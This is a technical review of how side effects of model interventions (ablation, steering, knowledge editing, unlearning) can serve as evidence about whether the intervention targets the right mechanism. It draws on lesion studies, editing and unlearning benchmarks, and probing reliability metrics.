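# Side effects as evidence of whether a model intervention targets the right mechanism

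## Interventions, locations and side effects

A language model is a neural network that, given a text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To find out how a model produces some behaviour, or to remove that behaviour, researchers often change the model's inner workings directly. These interventions include switching off a component, adding a vector to the signals passing through the network, and altering the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The target effect of an intervention is the change in behaviour the researcher intends. Any other change in behaviour, good or bad, is a side effect. A harmful side effect counts as damage if the target effect does not require it.

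Damage to unrelated abilities is a practical problem, since a model that loses most of its chemistry knowledge along with a nerve agent recipe is not much use to a chemist. Researchers also treat this damage as evidence about whether they intervened in the right place. They tend to conclude that they chose the wrong place if unrelated abilities suffer and the right place if those abilities stay intact. Whether either conclusion is justified depends on what else can cause damage or hide it.

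Suppose a model correctly links a certain athlete to basketball, and an engineer wants to remove only that fact. The target effect is that the model stops making this link. If the model also stops recognising other basketball players, that is damage. If it no longer lists the athlete among the league's point guards, that is a required consequence, also known as a ripple effect, because the change has to follow if the fact is really gone.

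### What there is to change

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. For each token the model carries a vector up through the stack, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes two outputs and adds both to the stream:

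$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$, $a_l$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which takes $x_l + a_l$ as input. Attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, while the MLP works on each token's stream separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing components, describes a common view of the MLP as a memory in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. On that view, the athlete's sport would be stored in neurons that respond to the athlete's name and add a vector representing basketball to the stream. Attention heads would then carry this information to the position where the model produces the answer.

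Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Changing the output of one head therefore changes the input of every later layer, including layers that have nothing to do with sport.

Interventions on this machinery come in three families. Ablation replaces an activation, meaning any value that the network computes as it runs, with a fixed value:

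$$o \rightarrow c$$

The constant $c$ is usually zero or the average of $o$ over many texts. In the example, the engineer might zero out the few neurons that respond most strongly to the athlete's name.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to an activation, typically to the residual stream at some layer:

$$z \rightarrow z + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that bring out a trait and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. Here, $v$ could be the average for basketball players minus the average for other athletes, with a negative $\alpha$. Adding this vector pushes every athlete away from basketball unless the engineer applies it only when the one name appears.

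Editing and unlearning change the weights themselves. The engineer collects a forget set of examples that the model should lose and a retain set of examples that it should keep, and searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise a combined loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In a simple version of unlearning, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the model's prediction error on the retain set and $L_{\text{forget}}$ is minus its prediction error on the forget set, so training increases the error on the forget set. In editing, the first term instead rewards a new answer, such as "tennis". Zhang and colleagues also include a mask in the formula, which marks the weights that may change and freezes the rest. The choice of mask reflects a belief about where in the model the targeted mechanism is located.

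### Claims about location

A localization claim is a claim that particular components or directions in a model carry a behaviour or piece of knowledge, for instance that certain neurons in layer 12 store an athlete's sport. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe how researchers usually argue for such a claim. They choose a candidate location by some heuristic, run the model on some inputs and record the activations there, then edit those activations and generate new outputs. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count that as evidence for the claim. In a well-known case, researchers picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because simple classifiers were best at distinguishing true from false answers when using those heads' activations, and steering the 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch doubt that such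 a success is much evidence about location, since random heads did as well once they optimised the edit.

An intervention is faithful if it works by changing the mechanism that the model uses for the target behaviour. An intervention can succeed in changing the behaviour without being faithful. For example, an engineer who wants a model to forget that an athlete plays basketball could block the word "basketball" at the last layer whenever the athlete's name occurs in the prompt. The model would then pass a simple test, but the weights that store the fact would be unchanged.

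Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Several hypotheses about the mechanism fit the same observation, and Joshi and colleagues call this set of hypotheses an equivalence class. Side effects might narrow the set, because two locations that give the same target effect can still differ in what else they disturb.

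Inspecting a component is a poor substitute for testing it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that heads with readable attention patterns are often dispensable, while critical heads can perform computations that people can't interpret. The review also finds massive redundancy among heads, so ablating one that takes part in the mechanism may change nothing.

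### Entanglement

The ability an intervention targets often shares components with other abilities, which makes it harder to tell from damage to those abilities whether the intervention was in the wrong location. This sharing is called entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes what is shared as representations, processing pathways or parameters.

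Features overlap partly because a network has a limited number of dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. As a result, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity.

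A little geometry shows what this does to an intervention. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more features than that must let some of them overlap. Let $v$ be the direction for basketball and $u$ the direction for some unrelated feature, both of length one, and suppose a later layer measures the unrelated feature as $u \cdot x$. After steering, it gets

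$$u \cdot (x + \alpha v) = u \cdot x + \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

The measurement of the unrelated feature moves by $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $u \cdot v$ is the overlap between the steering direction and the feature's direction. This shift is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. With an overlap of 0.05 and a strength of −20, the feature shifts by −1. Whether that hurts depends on how large the feature's values normally are, but the shift occurs even though the engineer steered along exactly the right direction.

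Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of entanglement on real training runs. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying the entanglement between biology and everything else (how much structure they shared), and then unlearned biology from each model. At the same level of forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on the retained text as the most entangled one under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, the gap was only 1.3-fold, with overlapping standard errors. All six models used the same data and unlearning algorithms, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the change in training may have altered more than entanglement.

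### The inference in both directions

Take a researcher who has achieved the target effect and is unsure about the location. By Bayes' rule, observing damage multiplies the odds that the location is wrong by

$$\frac{P(\text{damage} \mid \text{wrong location})}{P(\text{damage} \mid \text{right location})}$$

and a clean result multiplies the odds that it is right by the corresponding ratio for no damage, with the right location on top. Some invented figures show how the ratios behave. If interventions cause damage 80 times in 100 at wrong locations and 60 times in 100 at right ones, damage multiplies the odds of a wrong location by only 1.33, while a clean result doubles the odds of a right one. The two directions of the inference can differ a good deal in strength, and a researcher needs both frequencies to know either.

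Entanglement makes damage more common even when an intervention targets the right location. The retain term in an unlearning loss penalises damage wherever the optimiser changes the weights, so it makes clean results more common even at wrong locations. Zhang and colleagues rate the side effects of localized weight changes as low and those of ablation and steering as moderate, partly because many weight-changing methods include such a term. They also warn that a badly chosen set of weights or polysemantic features can cause side effects. A reader who sees only the damage cannot tell which of these caused it.

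Designers of unlearning methods nevertheless rely on the link between location and damage. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes several methods that edit only selected weights. SalUn updates the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, and WAGLE updates those it estimates contribute most to unlearning. CLUE traces the circuits (connected sets of components) used for the forget set and fine-tunes only the neurons that are not shared with other knowledge. *SPARE* (2026) scores each weight for its importance to the forget set and freezes every weight below a threshold, which is meant to preserve the model's general capabilities. CLUE spares shared neurons even though the target knowledge uses them, so it could do little damage and still leave part of the mechanism in place.

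Some researchers explicitly treat side effects as evidence about location. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove people's identities from models that process images and text. Updating a selected band of MLP layers produced substantial forgetting while retention stayed high, whereas updating random layers produced forgetting only as retention collapsed. The paper concludes that the benefit is specific to the selected layers. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that locating knowledge helps to remove it. Even when they knew where the knowledge was, they found no reliable advantage in targeting that location.

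### Lesion studies

Neuropsychologists have long used the effects of brain damage to infer where abilities are located. A patient whose injury impairs one ability and spares another shows a single dissociation, which is weak evidence that the injured area serves only the impaired ability. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking also uses the knee but puts less strain on it.

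A double dissociation rules out that explanation. It requires one lesion that impairs the first function but not the second, and another that does the opposite. In the textbook case, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. For the athlete, the engineer would need one set of neurons whose ablation removes the model's knowledge of the sport but not of the birthplace, and another whose ablation does the reverse.

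Many researchers took this pattern as near-proof of separate modules, but Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that it can arise without them. He lesioned a simulated network that pronounces words by way of their meanings and has no separable components. Some lesions hurt abstract words more, and others hurt concrete words more. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that concrete words had more semantic features in the network, so they made better use of the connections among meaning units and depended less on those from spelling to meaning, although both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

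McClelland and Lupyan then produced a double dissociation of their own in a network that used a single system to learn the past tenses of both regular and exceptional English verbs. The intact network got every verb right. With 80% of its connections removed before training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. When they instead often left the regular ending out of the training examples, it scored 38% on regulars and 97% on exceptions.

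Selective deficits can also arise by chance. Malharin and colleagues built an even simpler network and damaged a hundred copies of it at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but in some copies it hurt concrete words more, at every level of damage from 10% to 80%. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes such cases to the tails of a normal distribution of performance. A researcher who ablates one set of heads once and finds a selective deficit may have found such a case. Location still mattered in these networks, since damage among the meaning units led only to concrete-word deficits. The pattern of damage therefore carried some information about the division of labour, though much less than is assumed on the modular reading.

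Several groups now do similar work by lesioning language models. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) places this work in the tradition of the early network simulations and argues that broad benchmarks make it hard to connect a damaged component to a specific linguistic function. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) finds that lesions to attention and to MLP layers produce different symptom profiles, but that the symptoms occur in very different combinations from those seen in human patients. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), lesions that produced the same impairment on different tasks shared heads, but a lesion found using one task rarely produced that impairment on another. A localization claim based on one task may therefore hold only for that task.

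Suddenly silencing part of the brain can also give misleading results. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that briefly silenced part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed performed it normally when tested days later, without practice in between. One rat underwent both procedures and showed both results.

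The team found the reason in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif turned the birds' courtship song into something like the babble of juveniles, while birds with permanent Nif lesions sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, an area essential for song. HVC activity collapsed right after a lesion, then recovered along with the song over the following hours and days. HVC could support song without Nif, but not in the first hours after its input changed. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports a related complication within the cortex, where suppressing a small population of neurons changed activity in the surrounding network in varied ways.

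When an engineer ablates an attention head in a language model, the later layers receive a residual stream that may differ from anything in training. Because the weights are fixed, those layers do not adjust to the change over time. An ability that fails as a result may have depended only on the head's output staying within its usual range, not on what the head computes.

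## Deciding in advance which changes count as damage

Suppose an engineer makes a model forget that an athlete plays basketball, and afterwards the model can't name the athlete's team either. Someone who believes the engineer edited the right location will call this a required consequence, and a sceptic will call it damage. Both labels are easy to defend once the results are in. A label chosen then reflects the researchers' opinion of the location, so it isn't evidence about whether the location is right. The engineer therefore needs to write down the expected changes before measuring anything.

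The list has to separate required consequences from near neighbours, which resemble the target but don't depend on it, and from remote abilities. For the athlete it might look like this:

| Question | Group | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does the athlete play? | Target effect | The model no longer answers "basketball" | The intervention failed |
| Which team and league does the athlete play in? | Required consequence | The model no longer knows | The change is shallow |
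| What is the athlete's birthplace? | Near neighbour | No change | Damage |
| Which sport does another basketball player play? | Near neighbour | Still "basketball" | Damage |
| What is 17 × 24? | Remote ability | No change | Damage |

The team is on the list of required consequences because a model that knows the athlete's team, and knows that it is a basketball team, can infer the sport. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that facts often remain recoverable through this kind of multi-hop reasoning after a model has stopped recalling them directly. The engineer could block the inference by removing either the link from athlete to team or the link from team to sport, but removing the second would also damage the model's knowledge of the team. The paper's method automates this choice by mapping the supporting facts as a graph and computing a minimum cut, which is the set of links with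 the lowest total weight whose removal blocks every path to the target.

Replacing a fact creates different requirements from deleting it. If the engineer changes an athlete's sport from basketball to tennis, some questions have a definite new answer, such as that the athlete plays with a racket. After a deletion, the model only has to stop giving the old answer.

### Neighbourhood tests

A widely used test of near neighbours comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). One example edit gives the physicist Pierre Curie the field of medicine. After the edit, the model should find "medicine" more probable than "physics" for Curie, including when the question is reworded. For other subjects whose correct answer is "physics", it should still satisfy

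$$P(\text{physics}) > P(\text{medicine})$$

The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts, about ten per edit, that pass.

A comparison with an older benchmark, zsRE, shows why the neighbours have to be close. Its control questions are about unrelated facts from a very large pool. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL on a new fact lowered accuracy on these questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%, which looks harmless. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%.

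*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the test stricter by placing the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. The model then has to name another physicist's field right after the statement that Curie works in medicine.

Passing a neighbourhood test doesn't mean that the edit went deep. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* compares several methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

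| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME, which writes the fact into one MLP layer | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Limited fine-tuning does as well as ROME if we look only at its effects on neighbouring facts, but the model still prefers the old answer for more than half of the reworded prompts. The limit keeps the side effects small partly because the edit changes little beyond the sentence in the training example.

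### Ripple effects

Rewording is the mildest test of depth. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, went further and built RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks facts up to two steps away from the edit. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test type | What the model should say after the edit | Group |
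|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Required consequence |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Required consequence |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Required consequence |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has this sibling | Required consequence |
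| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Near neighbour |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Near neighbour |

The benchmark has 4,000 edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had successfully introduced the intended fact, and only test questions for which the model gave the underlying facts correctly before the edit. Without the second filter, a researcher could mistake a gap in the model's original knowledge for a failure of the edit to update related facts.

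Three methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% correct across the models. The alias tests were easy, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. On GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 26.5% to 39.1% on logical generalization, depending on the method, and from 13.6% to 39.1% on the two compositional tests. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly make surface-level changes that don't spread to related facts.

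The scores for relation specificity were just as poor, at 34.4% to 39.1%. This test covers facts that the model knew before the edit and should have kept, so it lost roughly three in five of them. The same edits changed too little in one respect and too much in another, which an average over all six tests would hide. An edit that changed one answer and nothing else would score 100% on preservation and relation specificity but fail logical generalization and both compositional tests.

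The wrong answers help to tell these failures apart. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures of ROME on each of three models. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of cases, as expected if the edit never reached that fact. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or something like "unknown". So even when an edit fails to ripple correctly to a related fact, it often changes the model's answer.

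Later papers differ on which ripple effects are hardest to get right. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) points to two-step questions and notes that performance falls as the number of steps grows, whereas *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging category. On GPT-2, the hardest category depended on the editing method, with MEND doing worst on two-step questions and ROME on logical generalization. Results also depend on the subject of the fact. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. An engineer who tests an edit on an obscure athlete may therefore get a misleading impression of how it will work on a famous one.

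An intervention can produce the right ripple effects without targeting the right mechanism. The best results on RippleEdits came from putting the new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to imagine that it was true. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average, even though it left the model's weights, and so the stored fact, unchanged.

### Superficial unlearning

For deletion, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, a benchmark presented at the EMNLP conference, combine both kinds of failure in one definition. They represent each fact as a triple, such as (Tom Cruise, country, USA), and each question as the set of triples needed to answer it. Let $T_f$ be the triples in the forget set and $T_j$ those behind some other question that the model answered correctly before. Unlearning is superficial if

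$$T_f \cap T_j \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and the model still answers correctly, or}$$

$$T_f \cap T_j = \varnothing \ \text{ and the model now answers wrongly.}$$

A model that has unlearned Tom Cruise's citizenship should be unable to name the continent of his country, but should still identify Andy Warhol as American. If the definition is taken literally, a single lucky guess or stray error makes a method superficial, so the scores are more informative than the label "superficial".

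The benchmark covers 200 famous people, with 664 basic questions, 1,992 paraphrases, 1,714 multi-hop questions and 4,671 questions about other subjects that share the same answer. Yang and colleagues unlearned 5% of the basic questions (the forget set) from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model until its accuracy on them fell to chance. Accuracy on the same-answer questions fell from 79.6% to 37.2% under gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, and to 66.5% when they added a retain term.

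The multi-hop score averages how often the model fails questions that depend on forgotten facts and how often it correctly answers questions that depend on retained ones. A model that treats both kinds of question alike scores 50. The existing methods scored between 48.3 and 53.2, so they barely distinguished between them. After gradient ascent with a retain term had removed the fact of Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, the probability the model assigned to the right answer about her country's currency went from 0.5756 to 0.5757. Removing the fact of Khloé Kardashian's birthplace with the same method cut the probability it assigned to the singer Jamie Grace being born in Los Angeles from 0.56 to 0.26.

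Yang and colleagues' method, KLUE, updates only the 5% of MLP neurons that contribute most to the target answers in context. It reached 74.7% accuracy on the same-answer questions and 58.2 on the multi-hop score. Restricting updates to these neurons helped preserve same-answer accuracy, but stopping training on each question once the model had forgotten it helped more. Accuracy fell to 68.5% without the neuron restriction, and to 63.0% when the method kept the restriction but continued training on forgotten questions.

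The definition also conflicts with the athlete table. The triple (athlete, team, Lakers) isn't in a forget set that contains only (athlete, sport, basketball), so FaithUn would count losing the team as an error, even though a model that keeps the team can infer the sport. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested for such correlated facts and found that evaluations which ignore them overestimate how well unlearning works. An engineer has to decide whether to remove only the stored statement or also any facts from which the model could reconstruct it. Losing a fact like the athlete's team is damage in the first case but required in the second.

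### The retraining standard

Unlearning has a standard that doesn't rely on anyone's list. The ideal unlearned model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and the retrained model $\theta_r$ over $m$ test inputs as

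$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i) \rVert^2$$

and call the two equivalent if $d$ is below some small tolerance.

Under this standard, only losses that retraining would have avoided count as damage. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about the athlete's team correctly before unlearning and 79% after, while a model retrained without the deleted articles answers 86% correctly. Of the 11 points lost, 4 follow from the missing data and 7 are damage.

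Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, apply the comparison to single examples, because an average can look fine while a few predictions are far off. They removed the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier. The closer a remaining digit was to 9 in the model's shared representations, the more accuracy it lost compared with retraining.

The retraining standard applies to removing data, but an engineer often wants to remove a fact. If some articles about the athlete stay in the training set, the retrained model may still name the athlete's sport correctly. To use retraining as the reference, the engineer would have to find and remove every document that states or implies the fact.

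The more common obstacle is the compute that retraining requires. Unlearning exists to avoid retraining, and Dolgova and Stich note that the retrained model's predictions are unavailable without it. The comparison is practical for small models, or when researchers teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and need to repeat only that stage. Ablation and steering don't remove training data, so they have no obvious retrained model to match.

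Even with unlimited computing power, the target may not be well defined. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders and then applied identical unlearning. Accuracy loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. They also prove that the predictions of two simplified linear models, each trained in two stages, diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues. A method that uses only the forget set and ignores the training history can't bring both to the same retrained model. The result doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, prepare for unlearning during training, or have formal guarantees under stronger assumptions.

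### How far the damage reaches

When researchers can't retrain the model, they usually compare the changed model with the original. A retrained model would have shown which changes to expect, so without one they have to decide this by how they sort the test questions. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, sort by distance from the forget set. The first layer, L1, is the forget set itself, where the loss is intended. L2 is other text on the same topic, and L3 is text on different topics.

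They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then used three algorithms to make two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, unlearn each of the 100 sets separately. They measured the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means the model got worse at predicting the text.

Damage decreased with distance in all six combinations of model and algorithm. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 on L1, 3.80 on L2 and 2.42 on L3. Under the two gentler algorithms, the ratio stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 even on L1, so the amount of damage depended heavily on the algorithm.

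Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge it could use to answer questions, so Su and colleagues gave Llama a multiple-choice test on the same passages after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on L1, 3.6 on L2 and 2.9 on L3, so the drop was almost as large on unrelated topics as on related ones. These drops are measured against the original model, and a model retrained without the passages might also have lost some accuracy on L2. That is a less plausible explanation for the L3 loss, because removing 50 passages on one topic should make little difference to the others.

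Su and colleagues also tried to forecast the damage before any unlearning took place. They divided the change on an evaluation set $e$ by the change on the forget set $f$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on } e)}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on } f)}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no spillover, and 1 means that $e$ was damaged as much as the target. The Llama averages above give about 0.81 for L2 and 0.54 for L3. The best predictor in each setting used only features of the texts and explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in $\rho$ on topics left out of its training. The strongest single feature was the distance between the two sets in an embedding space. An engineer could use these predictions to decide where to put most of the test questions.

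### Choosing the test questions

The engineer should include only questions that the model answers correctly before the intervention, and report the results for each group separately. Near neighbours need at least two kinds of question, because each kind catches a different fault. An intervention that suppresses the word "basketball" everywhere will damage answers about other basketball players. One that disrupts everything attached to the athlete's name will leave those answers intact but damage the answer about where the athlete was born. For a steering vector, the list should also include other behaviours that the vector might shift, such as how often the model refuses requests.

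Human judgement about what is related isn't enough for choosing which neighbours to test. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted effects follow closeness in the model's internal representations, which can differ from closeness in meaning, so some neighbours should be chosen by measuring which facts have similar representations. In models that also process images, neighbours may be things that look similar. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons could impair recognition of tools or sports equipment.

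A broad benchmark is best suited to testing abilities remote from the intervention's target. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, can reveal general harm but easily misses local damage. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 questions test abilities close to the target, and the model gets all of them wrong after the intervention. These errors lower the overall score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which few researchers would notice. The multiple-choice format can also hide damage, because a model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a coherent answer.

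In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for what such benchmarks miss in models that had kept their scores on them. They count a prompt as a knowledge hole if it is a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer. To find holes near the target, they took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. For a forgotten text on mixing chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Up to 75.2% of the answers to these questions got the lowest possible rating, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

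For more distant topics the figure reached 98.7%. Ko and colleagues trained a second model to find prompts that the unlearned model answered badly, and kept those that earned the highest reward, so the figure shows that such failures exist far from the target but not how common they are in everyday use. The search also has to take place after the intervention, so its prompts can't be listed beforehand. The engineer can still write down the four conditions in advance, and can estimate how frequent the damage is from a separate set of questions chosen without looking at the changed model.

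## Comparing interventions at equal effect on the target

Weak interventions usually have few side effects, so an engineer who ranks interventions by damage alone will tend to pick the weakest. Suppose one way of removing the athlete's sport lowers accuracy on near neighbours by 2 points and another lowers it by 8. If the first removes the fact for 30% of phrasings and the second for 95%, these figures don't show which was better targeted. The engineer has to compare the two at the same effect on the target, or use a score that combines target effect and damage.

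### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) builds such a score for interventions on activations. It uses BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, and sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model chooses between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy", singular). The number of the noun just before the blank ("keys", plural) is a non-target property, because it doesn't affect which verb form is correct. An ideal intervention would make the subject plural in BERT's activations and leave the other noun's number unchanged.

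To find out what the activations encode, Canby and colleagues trained validation probes, which are small classifiers that take an activation and give a probability for each value of a property. They used different sentences from those used to build the interventions, and balanced them so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number could partly rely on the other noun.

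They compare the probes' outputs by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$\delta(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Completeness measures how far the target property has moved to where it should be. If the intervention is meant to set a new value, then

$$C = 1 - \delta(p_{\text{after}}, p_{\text{goal}})$$

where $p_{\text{goal}}$ puts all the probability on that value. If the intervention is meant to erase the property, the goal is the uniform distribution $u$ over its $k$ possible values. No distribution is further than $1 - 1/k$ from uniform, so a correction factor stretches the scale down to 0:

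$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(p_{\text{after}}, u)$$

Selectivity measures how little a non-target property has moved. With $q$ for the probe's output on that property,

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(q_{\text{after}}, q_{\text{before}})}{m}, \qquad m = \max\left(1 - \min_i q_{\text{before},i},\ \max_i q_{\text{before},i}\right)$$

where $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting point. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

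$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

Suppose that after an intervention the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the subject is plural. The distance from the goal is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. For the other noun, suppose the probability of "plural" falls from 0.90 to 0.54. The distance is 0.36 and $m$ is 0.9, so selectivity is $1 - 0.36/0.9 = 0.6$. The table compares this intervention with a weaker one and with none at all:

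| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ranking by selectivity alone would reverse this order. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0, or very slightly more if the probe wasn't certain of the original value.

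Canby and colleagues compared six methods, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
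| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The linear methods find directions that separate singular from plural and change the activation only along those directions. The nonlinear methods train a small neural network as a probe and adjust the activation until the probe outputs the new label. INLP and RLACE did the least damage but also changed the target least.

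AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the gap between their scores comes more from how each method changes activations along the classifiers' directions than from which directions it changes. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so an activation with number erased is unlike anything in the probes' training data.

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the model may encode number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output. If so, a linear intervention could do badly in layer 5 even if layer 5 is the right place to intervene.

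*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) applied the same three measures to the last layer of two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, moves the activation in the direction that raises the model's score for the new verb relative to the old one, without using a probe. On sentences from the same source, HDMI reached a reliability of 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia. AlterRep was more reliable than FGSM on Llama (0.77 to 0.42) but less reliable on Pythia (0.49 to 0.61). The advantage of linear methods in the last layer therefore didn't hold for every model, although some of the probes used by AlterRep and FGSM were also less accurate on Pythia.

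FGSM's selectivity on Pythia was 0.996, the highest of the four methods, but its completeness was only 0.44. On another grammatical task, with Llama, its completeness was 0.98 but its selectivity was only 0.05. Its reliability there was 0.10, whereas a plain average of the two scores would have been 0.51.

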